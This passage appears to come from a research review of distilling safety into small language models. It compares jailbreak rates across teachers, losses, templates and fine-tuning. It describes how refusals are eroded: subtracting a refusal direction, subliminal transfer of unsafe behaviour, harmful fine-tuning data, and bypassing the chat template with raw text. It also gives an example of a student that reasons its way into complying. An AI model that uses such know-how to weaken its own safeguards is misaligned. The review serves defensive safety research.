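Changing the training method didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, jailbreaks still succeeded 19.8% of the time. None of the learning rates they tried improved safety overall. The jailbreak success rate also rose for larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B went from 6.9% to 7.7%, a difference of about 27 answers out of 3,150, which could be chance.

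### Results in different languages

The decline was broadly similar in languages with large and medium amounts of training text. The results diverged in Swahili and Javanese, which have much less text online and were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Training reduced the invalid share by about 10%, and the unsafe share rose by about the same amount. Part of Qwen's apparent loss of safety therefore came from becoming more fluent, since a model has to write intelligible Swahili before it can give harmful advice in it. If the 10% means percentage points, Swahili alone would account for about one point of the 2.6-point rise in Qwen's unsafe answers across all ten languages.

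Llama's jailbreak success rate fell by 3% in the two languages. It gave half as many invalid answers in Javanese, and most of the answers that replaced them were safe. Llama therefore became more fluent and safer in an unfamiliar language, whereas the same kind of training made another student more fluent but less safe.

Llama's safety also varied widely between languages. To check GPT-4o's labels, the team had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade a full set of 3,150 Llama answers. GPT-4o labelled 9 of the English answers and 129 of the Swahili ones unsafe, while Claude labelled 8 and 133. Because these totals are close, the difference between the languages is unlikely to come from how one judge labels answers.

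### Borderline refusals

Many of o1-mini's safe answers went beyond a plain refusal. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it mentioned motorways and lower unemployment but added that these couldn't be separated from his crimes. The fine-tuned Gemma answered the same question with a list of Hitler's ideas that included antisemitism.

Zhang and colleagues call answers like o1-mini's "boundary" refusals, meaning that they are technically safe but discuss the harmful subject in some depth. They used another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to sort all the training answers. It labelled 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary refusals and 9.7% as neither. The team then trained new students on the simple refusals alone.

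| Student | Before training | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started. Gemma still ended up less safe, but removing the other answers more than halved the increase in its jailbreak success rate.

This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the borderline ones. The team also removed the "neither" group, which includes answers that complied with a harmful request. Training on those is an obvious way to make a student less safe, and Li and colleagues' selection rule would have excluded them. The new dataset was also 43% smaller. Training on a random sample of the same size would show the effect of the smaller dataset, and removing only the "neither" group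 would show the effect of those answers.

The borderline category is broad, too. The sorting instructions counted lists, bullet points and maths questions as warning signs because earlier research had linked such formats to weaker safety, so the benefit might come partly from removing those formats. The comparison includes only jailbreak success and maths accuracy, so it is also unclear whether Llama's low score of 5.9 reflects more refusals or more invalid answers.

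Removing these answers didn't prevent the loss in maths. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals. Qwen's fell from 92.1% to 87.5% and 87.7% respectively, and Gemma's fell by a similar amount. The damage probably comes from training only on safety prompts, whatever the style of the refusals. Mixing in ordinary tasks might reduce it.

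### Teaching the reasoning behind a refusal

A student might learn more from a refusal that comes with the teacher's reasoning. In *deliberative alignment*, a method developed at OpenAI, the teacher receives a prompt and a written safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. The student trains on both the reasoning and the answer.

A 2026 study tested this with seven teachers and six students. Six of the teachers were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak for four of the students and five of the teachers.

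| Student | Before | R1 Qwen 1.5B | R1 Llama 8B | R1 Qwen 32B | R1 Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 25.6 | 47.3 | 20.4 |

A larger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. The 70B teacher more than doubled the attack success rate of the small Llama student, while the 8B teacher cut it by about two fifths. The 8B teacher also did best in the table for two of the three Qwen students, but it did badly with the Gemma 3 1B student, which scored 41.0 with it and 18.2 with the 1.5B teacher.

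Low attack success can come with a large loss of capability. Qwen2.5 7B was safest with the 1.5B teacher, but it then solved only 24.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.7% with the 32B teacher. A provider that compares teachers by safety alone could choose one that leaves the student much less capable.

The ranking also depends on the test. With the 70B teacher, Qwen2.5 7B became slightly less safe on WildJailbreak but much safer against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 18%.

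Students sometimes copied the form of the reasoning without reaching the right conclusion. When asked to help a fictional scientist make a virus deadlier, a student refused in one reply. In another, it went through the safety policies, decided that the request broke none of them because it was fiction, and concluded that it should comply.

The researchers suspected that the unsafe replies came from the original student's behaviour, which the new training had not fully replaced. To test this, they sampled several replies to each prompt and ranked them, favouring those with less internal similarity to the original model. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks. The method still worked after further training with reinforcement learning.

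The same selection did little for ordinary instruction-tuned models when the researchers used a fixed layer for the comparison. This suggests that the distilled students kept their old behaviors alongside the new ones. It is less clear how much of the gain a provider could expect in practice, because the results were better when the researchers picked the best layer for each model.

### What a weakened teacher passes on

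König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, varied the safety of one teacher while keeping everything else the same, which none of the experiments above did. They subtracted the refusal feature from the teacher's activations. Subtracting more of it suppresses more refusals, and the teacher doesn't need to be retrained.

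The teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each weakened to five different levels. At each level, the teacher answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same model family trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the unweakened teacher. The researchers discarded failed or repetitive answers, then tested every model on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

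They define the transfer ratio as

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the attack success rates of students and teachers. At the second-strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate was 83%, up from 4%, and its student's rate was 41%, compared with 6% for the control. The student therefore picked up 35 of the teacher's 79 points, a ratio of 0.44.

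| Strength of subtraction | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, but Qwen students got worse much earlier. With only 100 test prompts, the small differences could be due to chance, but the large ones are clear. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Llama student at strength 0.20 is 17.5% to 34.3%, well above the control's 0.6% to 7.0%.

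So the choice of prompts doesn't fully limit what a student can learn from a teacher's text. These students' training included no harmful prompts, yet the teacher's answers to harmless prompts changed how they responded to harmful ones. Researchers call the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it *subliminal learning*.

The name may overstate how hidden the signal was. A teacher with weakened refusals might also give fewer warnings or agree more readily when it answers a harmless question, and the filter didn't screen for that. König and colleagues didn't subtract a random direction for comparison, so general damage to the teacher could explain part of the effect. This is especially true for Llama at the strongest setting, where 19% of the teacher's test outputs were garbled.

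*Subliminal learning* also occurs outside chat. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that agents picked up unsafe behaviors from filtered data. In a setting where the agents' tool calls actually ran, the effect was 20 points above a control with the same data format, though it varied greatly between training runs. A provider therefore can't judge a teacher just by checking its answers for harmful content.

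Attack success was only one point higher for the Llama control student, and two points higher for the Qwen one, than for the intact teachers whose answers they were trained on. This is reassuring about off-the-shelf teachers, but every student came from the same model family as its teacher, so the result may not apply to o1-mini and its students.

### Why safe answers can make a student less safe

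One explanation is that students imitate refusal phrases without learning what makes a request harmful. Li and colleagues' rewritten openings give this some support, since they changed Llama's refusal rate without a new teacher. The explanation also fits the student that cited safety policies and then complied. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about their students, but their experiment doesn't separate learned phrases from learned principles. In one of their examples, o1-mini plainly refused a Korean question about sending anthrax, but the Llama student gave handling advice without even copying the refusal phrase.

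There is less direct evidence that narrow prompt coverage matters. No experiment described here widened the range of prompts while keeping the number and style of refusals fixed. The closest is the test in Swahili and Javanese, where Llama improved and Qwen got worse. Coverage may well matter, but these results don't show how much.

The evidence on borderline refusals is stronger because Zhang and colleagues removed them and measured the result, although they also removed other answers. But a refusal with an explanation isn't necessarily harmful. In the Claude experiment, the Llama student shifted from flat refusals to refusals with analysis or advice, and its overall refusal rate still rose. Whether an explanation causes trouble may depend on how much of the harmful request it answers.

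Even a perfect set of refusals might not have protected Gemma. After training on simple refusals alone, its jailbreak success rate was still seven points above its starting value, and fine-tuning itself is a likely contributor.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned aligned student models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. They trained some students only on the dataset's answers, and trained others to also match the probabilities of a larger teacher from the same family. The table gives attack success rates on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests.

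| Student | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Gemma-2-2B-IT, the model that did worst with o1-mini's refusals, also lost by far the most safety here. It lost as much without a teacher as with one, so its refusals seem unusually easy to weaken. The teacher did matter for Llama, whose attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 22.5% without a teacher and to 39.8% with one.

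The damage depended heavily on formatting. The students in the table trained with their chat template. When Budathoki and colleagues left out the template's special tokens during distillation, Gemma scored only 19.2 on SORRY-Bench. Its refusal feature also stayed almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, compared with 0.53 when training used the template. However, its instruction following improved less. They did not test in this experiment whether leaving out the tokens would also help when the training data consist of refusals.

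All of these students were already aligned, so training could weaken the refusal behavior they had. Base models have little of it to lose, and training on written refusals has worked better for them. In the KAIST paper's 2026 results, base students trained on refusals from a public dataset gave few harmful answers. The small base model that learned off-policy from SafeLM also gave few at first. Refusals written by a ready-made teacher may therefore be more useful for making a base model safe than for improving a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

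## Correcting the student's own answers token by token

Refusals written by a teacher don't show a student how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation can, because the student trains on its own answers. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the procedure, which borrows from methods for training robots by imitation:

1. The student receives a prompt and samples an answer from its own probabilities.
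2. The frozen teacher reads the prompt and the answer. At each position, it gives its probabilities for the next token, based on what the student has written so far.
3. The loss adds up the gaps between the two models' distributions over all positions.
4. An update to the student's weights reduces the loss, and the updated student writes the next answer.

The student must already write passable text, or the teacher has nothing useful to assess. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started from students that had been through ordinary fine-tuning. Their students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with standard distillation on summarisation, translation and arithmetic.

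### The on-policy loss

With $q$ for the student's distribution and $p$ for the teacher's, the loss that Shang and colleagues used for safety is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;\hat y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\parallel p(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the safety dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\hat y$ is the student's answer. This is the reverse KL divergence.

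After 250 training steps, one of their students answered a request for email-scraping tools with an apology, continued with "However" and then described some popular tools. The loss can correct this kind of error, even though text written by a good teacher would rarely include it. By step 500, the student refused without recommending any tools.

Suppose only three tokens can follow the apology, with the invented probabilities below. Reverse KL pushes the student's logit for token $i$ by $q_i\,(D-\log(q_i/p_i))$, where $D$ is the divergence at that position, which is 1.27 here. Forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, pushes it by $p_i-q_i$.

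| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "However" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.73 | −0.55 |
| "This" | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.43 | +0.05 |
| End of answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.31 | +0.50 |

Both losses push "However" down, but reverse KL does so more strongly. Reverse KL gives its largest upward push to "This", an acceptable continuation that already had a fairly high probability under the student, while forward KL mostly pushes up the teacher's most likely token.

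Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *MiniLLM* that reverse KL suits small students. A small model can't reproduce everything a large one might write, and forward KL makes it assign probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce. The argument also applies to safety, where a student doesn't need to learn every way of phrasing a refusal. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which uses the student itself as the teacher, gives this as its reason for choosing reverse KL.

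However, Gu and colleagues found that small students trained this way sometimes wrote degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher assigned high probability. They reduced the problem by sampling each token from a mixture of the two models, with a weight of 20% on the teacher.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the teacher's guidance more reliable on a student's wrong answers than on right ones, which partly eases Song and Zheng's concern about how reliable a teacher is after a student's mistakes. Those tests used knowledge and reasoning questions. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) discard answers on which the teacher's guidance conflicts with a reward for the final result. In safety training, a guard model could perhaps supply that reward.

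### A teacher with safety from pretraining

Shang and colleagues wanted a student that would keep refusing after further fine-tuning, so they chose a teacher known for doing so. SafeLM-1.7B comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored the web documents in its pretraining data for harm from 0 to 5 and treated them according to the score:

- Documents scoring 1 to 3 were rewritten with context and warnings. A page about postcards of lynchings, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
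- Documents scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. A further set of texts turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.
- Harmful passages also received a special warning token at random positions, making up 5% of their length.

To measure the effect of each change, Maini and colleagues pretrained several versions of the model, gave them ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on harmless GSM8K maths problems.

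| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| With ethics articles added | 20.0 |
| With warning tokens added | about 8 |

Removing harmful text altogether made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. The warning tokens helped much more in pretraining than in later fine-tuning, where they left the rate at about 30%.

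SafeLM falls between the two categories of teacher. Anyone can download it and use it without further training, but its developers needed a lot of resources to prepare it. They also relied on a ready-made aligned model. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the moderately harmful documents, and its Instruct version wrote the ethics articles. Text from an ordinary aligned model can therefore contribute to lasting safety when used in large-scale pretraining.

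### Which students stayed safe

Shang and colleagues distilled the base version of SafeLM into SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model with the same design and tokenizer but ordinary pretraining. The prompts came from SafeLM's pretraining data. For each prompt, the student wrote two answers of up to 256 tokens, and the loss compared the models on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. The loss would not directly adjust the probability of a refusal token outside those 16.

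This distillation term had a weight of 0.7 in the full loss. Ordinary training on conversations and safety examples, which taught the student to follow instructions, had a weight of 0.3.

The table gives average attack success rates before and after one pass through GSM8K. The last four columns split the "after" figure by benchmark. TDC is a set of harmful requests from a competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models.

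| Model | Before | After | HarmBench | TDC | JailbreakBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Student, no teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 | 15.00 | 20 | 17 | 4.62 |
| Student of an ordinarily aligned teacher, on-policy | 1.78 | 15.82 | 17.19 | 26 | 12 | 8.08 |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.31 | 15.47 | 12.19 | 26 | 16 | 7.69 |
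| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.16 | 5.16 | 6.88 | 8 | 5 | 0.77 |

Only the student trained on-policy with SafeLM as its teacher kept most of its safety, and it did better than the other students on all four benchmarks. The other three finished within two points of one another, which could easily be chance. That gap is too small to conclude that an ordinary teacher, or off-policy training, made the student less durable than no teacher.

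The successful student also kept its general ability. It averaged 48.2% on four capability tests, compared with 48.0% for the student without a teacher and 27.4% for SafeLM. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SafeLM scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing. A model can look safe because it is too weak to write a useful harmful answer, but the successful student's scores rule out that explanation for its safety.

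The gain may not come from having the student write the answers, because the runs also differed in KL direction, with forward KL off-policy and reverse KL on-policy. Budathoki and colleagues found some evidence that KL direction matters by itself. When they switched from forward to reverse KL on the same harmless instructions, attack success fell from 39.8% to 26.6% on HarmBench for their Llama student, and from 51.4% to 41.3% on SORRY-Bench for Gemma. Qwen hardly changed. They measured safety right after distillation and didn't test whether it lasted.

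Shang and colleagues also measured the probabilities of harmful words at the points where the original SmolLM2 had written them. On-policy distillation lowered these probabilities almost to SafeLM's level, and much further than off-policy distillation did. This fits their explanation that the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. However, they show only five words, which they chose because both SafeLM and its on-policy student strongly suppressed them.

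### What an ordinary aligned teacher passes on

The student of the ordinarily aligned teacher most closely matches the case of a provider that downloads an aligned model and uses it as a teacher. This student learned to refuse, but its refusals didn't last.

The teacher may contribute little even to the initial refusals. All the students also trained on ordinary safety examples, and training on these without a teacher brought attack success down to 2.58%. Adding the aligned teacher lowered it by less than one percentage point.

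A teacher is unlikely to give its students durable safety if its own safety isn't durable. The model without a teacher had the same kind of safety training as this teacher, and it lost much of its safety when fine-tuned on the same maths problems. Meta's aligned models have had far more training than either, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean maths data weakened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety too. A Llama teacher might do better than the one Shang and colleagues used, but there is little reason to expect its students' safety to be durable.

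If a provider deploys the student as it is, an ordinary aligned teacher may be good enough. If customers will fine-tune the student, the provider needs a more durable teacher or some protection during their fine-tuning, such as ReFT's filter. All four students scored below 3% before any further fine-tuning, so a safety test before release won't show whether a student will stay safe afterward. To find out, the provider has to fine-tune a copy and test it again.

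### When teacher and student split words differently

SafeLM is small, and a provider would probably want to use it with larger students from other families, but the loss above requires teacher and student to share a tokenizer. If they don't, the same answer can have a different number of tokens for each model, and their probabilities cover different vocabularies.

In an example from Shang and colleagues, a refusal mentions ammonium nitrate. SafeLM's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". An older method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), pairs tokens by position, so from this word onwards it compares predictions about different parts of the sentence. It also drops any tokens left over at the end.

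ULD also ignores which token each probability belongs to. It sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and adds up the differences between entries of the same rank. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the student gives "Sorry" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9. After sorting, both lists are 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss is zero even though the teacher would usually refuse and the student would usually comply.

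Shang and colleagues instead used General On-Policy Logit Distillation (GOLD), from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025). GOLD fixes the alignment in two stages:

1. It groups tokens so that each pair of groups covers the same stretch of text, and multiplies the probabilities within a group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, the whole word gets 0.45, which GOLD can compare with the teacher's probability for "ammonium".
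2. It matches tokens that have the same spelling in both vocabularies and compares their probabilities directly. Only tokens without a match go through ULD's sorting.

The table shows the results for two Llama base models, again before and after maths training.

| Student | Training | Before | After | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No teacher | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.3 |
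| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeLM with ULD | 1.05 | 23.58 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeLM with GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | No teacher | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | SafeLM with GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.5 |

With GOLD, a 1.7B teacher made both larger students more durable, though less so than the SmolLM2 student. With ULD, the 3B student ended up less safe than without a teacher.

The result for the 8B student is weaker than its average improvement of 4.8 points suggests, because 4.5 of those points come from TDC, where attack success fell from 28% to 10%. On HarmBench it only fell from 10.94% to 10.00%, and on JailbreakBench it rose from 15% to 18%. All TDC scores in the study are multiples of two points, so the benchmark probably has 50 prompts, which would make the 18-point drop a change in nine answers. The 3B student improved on all four benchmarks, although more than half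 of its gain also came from TDC.

The ordinary training examples also seem to help durability. When Shang and colleagues dropped them and trained the 3B student on the teacher's signal alone, attack success rose by 13.49 points after maths training, compared with 9.87 points when the examples were included. This was still less than the 18.19-point rise without a teacher.

How well GOLD works probably depends on how much the teacher's and student's vocabularies overlap. Overlap is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. Hugging Face used GOLD to teach small models an arithmetic game, with a Qwen3 model as the teacher.

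| Student | Overlap with teacher | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | nearly 1 | 0.076 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.016 | 0.424 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

Gemma learned almost nothing. The students differ in more than their tokenizers, so tokenizer overlap may not be the whole reason. Still, a provider with a Gemma student has reason to be wary of teachers from other families.

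GOLD's first implementation also had a serious bug. When only the student's tokenizer added a start-of-text token, as Llama 3's does, the two texts never lined up, and the code put the whole answer into a single group. Hugging Face described a fix in June 2026. The bug could have affected Hugging Face's own Llama result, which used such a pair of models. *CSD* (2026) describes a successor to GOLD called X-Token, which needs a manual check of how well each new pair of vocabularies matches.

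The teacher doesn't need to handle the same kinds of input as the student. Shang and colleagues used the text-only SafeLM to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which also reads images. Fine-tuning on science questions then raised attack success on harmful image prompts from zero to 8.82%, compared with a rise from zero to 33.26% for a version with safety training but no teacher.

### Harmful data removes the advantage

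The maths problems in these tests were harmless. Shang and colleagues also replaced some of them with harmful BeaverTails examples and tested the SmolLM2 students on 500 BeaverTails questions. Without any harmful data, attack success was 21.4% for the on-policy student and 38.4% for the student without a teacher. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. With 20% or more, the two students were about equally unsafe.

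SafeLM was much more robust than its student, at 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%, so much of its robustness didn't transfer. Even with 10% harmful data, the student did poorly compared with KAIST's ReFT, which kept harmful scores near 1 at the same proportion. The models and settings differ, but the main reason is probably that ReFT filters out the harmful examples during fine-tuning, whereas SafeLM's student is trained on them.

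Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples for several passes, after which it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. The rate was still above 60% with a decoding method that Maini and colleagues designed for SafeLM.

All the results on lasting refusals come from this one teacher because few alternatives exist. Li, Tang and colleagues call SafeLM the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Their approach might eventually produce another. They ran a small ready-made guard, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, over the pretraining text and inserted its verdict after each passage of up to about 100 words. The resulting model learned to check its own writing as it generated it.

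After harmful fine-tuning, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests if the provider mixed in a few of the original training examples and prompted the model to begin with a safety check. Without those two measures, it complied with 79.5%. The protection therefore depends on the provider controlling both fine-tuning and deployment.

There is some evidence that distillation can also transfer other properties acquired in pretraining. Shang and colleagues distilled a model that had never seen hazardous biology texts into Zephyr-7B, which had. The student's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell to 31.3% and was still only 32.0% after maths training, whereas a version whose knowledge had been removed by a standard method recovered from 28.1% to 36.3%.

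### The template used in training

In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, distilling on plain text, without the chat template's special tokens, largely protected Gemma's refusals and also helped Llama and Qwen. They tested every student with the template, as in a deployed chatbot, whichever format the student had trained on. The table gives attack success rates and a usefulness score based on overlap with reference answers.

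| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before distillation | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| | Chat template | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | Before distillation | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | Chat template | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Before distillation | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
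| | Plain text | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| | Chat template | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

Plain text was safer in every case, by 3.5 to 32 points on SORRY-Bench and by 5 to 13 on HarmBench. It preserved almost all of Qwen's safety and came close to doing the same for Gemma, but it improved usefulness much less.

Llama's 29.8% on HarmBench looks like an exception, but it may be due to chance or an effect specific to forward KL. With reverse KL and plain text, the same student scored 12.6%, close to its starting score.

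Using the template for half of the examples was a reasonable compromise for Llama, which got nearly all of the gain in usefulness with a SORRY-Bench rate of 28.2%. It worked less well for Gemma, whose rate reached 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave teacher and student different formats. They conclude that the student's format causes most of the safety loss, but their figures suggest that the combination of the two formats matters more. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma scored 18.3% when only the student used the template, 16.9% when only the teacher did and 51.4% when both did. The paper gives no usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs, so those students may have stayed safe partly because they learned less.

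Plain-text training also does more damage than the main results show. Without the chat template, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.9% before plain-text distillation to 41.0% after it, and Llama's rose from 35.2% to 50.6%. Refusals weakened more in the plain-text format used for training than in the chat format used for deployment. This protects users of an ordinary chatbot, but anyone who can send the model raw text can avoid the template.

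The same pattern suggests that a provider should teach refusals in the chat template, where the student will need them, and harmless tasks at least partly in plain text, though this combination is untested.

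## How close the teacher must be to the student

SafeLM gave more lasting safety to a student that shared its design than to larger Llama models, and refusals written by o1-mini made two students from other families less safe. Both results would make sense if how similar a teacher is to its student matters more than how strong the teacher is. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) states this idea mathematically and tests it on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Teaching such models to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the *safety tax*.

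### The closest safe target

Suppose a guard accepts or rejects every possible answer to a prompt. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over whole answers and $\alpha$ the total probability of the accepted ones. Removing the rejected answers and scaling up the rest gives a new distribution, $p^+$. For any training target $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \parallel p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \parallel p^+)$$

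The term $-\log\alpha$ is the same for every target, and the other term is zero only when $r = p^+$. The closest safe target is therefore the student's distribution with the rejected answers removed. A teacher whose answer probabilities differ from $p^+$ makes the other term positive, even if the guard accepts all of its answers.

The table works this out for a harmful request with three possible answers. The student complies 60% of the time, so $\alpha$ is 0.4.

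| Answer | Student | Student, filtered | Student told to refuse, filtered | Outside teacher, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short refusal | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from student | 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.58 |

Any safe target must be at least 0.92 from the student. The outside teacher is 0.67 farther than this minimum because it tends to explain its refusals, which the student rarely does.

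ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. For harmful prompts, the copy also receives an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The student then trains on the answers that the guard accepts, without seeing the instruction. In the example, the instruction adds less than 0.02 to the KL divergence. If the instruction cuts compliance with harmful prompts to 10%, the guard accepts 90% of the answers instead of 40%.

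For harmless prompts, the copy answers without any instruction, so filtering is the only change. If a share $\lambda$ of the prompts is harmful, the outside teacher's average cost exceeds ThinkSafe's by

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{harmless}} + \lambda\,(G_{\text{harmful}} - H)$$

where each $G$ is the outside teacher's extra cost on one kind of prompt and $H$ is the extra cost of the instruction. ThinkSafe has the lower cost unless the instruction distorts the student's refusals enough to outweigh both of the teacher's costs. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so a teacher of the same size as the student can still be a poor match.

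A low KL divergence means that the target changes the student little, but the student won't necessarily be safer or more capable. Explained refusals might be better than short ones, yet favoring them in the target increases the divergence. If the guard wrongly accepts a harmful answer, the closest target keeps that answer. The theorem describes ideal targets, and Lee and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited dataset will reach them, or that the student will keep its ability on other kinds of prompt.

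One of their experiments shows that closeness to the student isn't enough. They left out the instruction, sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the guard accepted all five. These answers come from the student's own distribution, so their KL divergence from the student is as low as possible. On Qwen3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers and over-refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas the full method lowered it to 4.5%. In the three-answer example, a prompt would pass this test about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$). The training data therefore consisted mostly of prompts that the student already handled safely.

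### ThinkSafe and teacher-written data

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two datasets written by larger models. SafeChain has 40,000 examples of reasoning and answers from a DeepSeek model. For STAR-1, a larger model reasoned about written safety policies, and a judge model picked the best 1,000 examples.

The students were Qwen3 models and R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output. In the table, "unwanted answers" is the average of four rates: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions. "Reasoning" is average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

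| Student | Measure | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unwanted answers | 35.27 | 37.58 | 25.61 | 17.38 |
| | Reasoning | 64.87 | 60.93 | 65.02 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unwanted answers | 22.58 | 31.64 | 20.36 | 5.05 |
| | Reasoning | 74.47 | 73.93 | 74.62 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unwanted answers | 19.57 | 29.44 | 15.44 | 4.50 |
| | Reasoning | 76.08 | 78.68 | 78.59 | 78.42 |
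| R1-Distill-1.5B | Unwanted answers | 50.24 | 45.83 | 47.66 | 42.20 |
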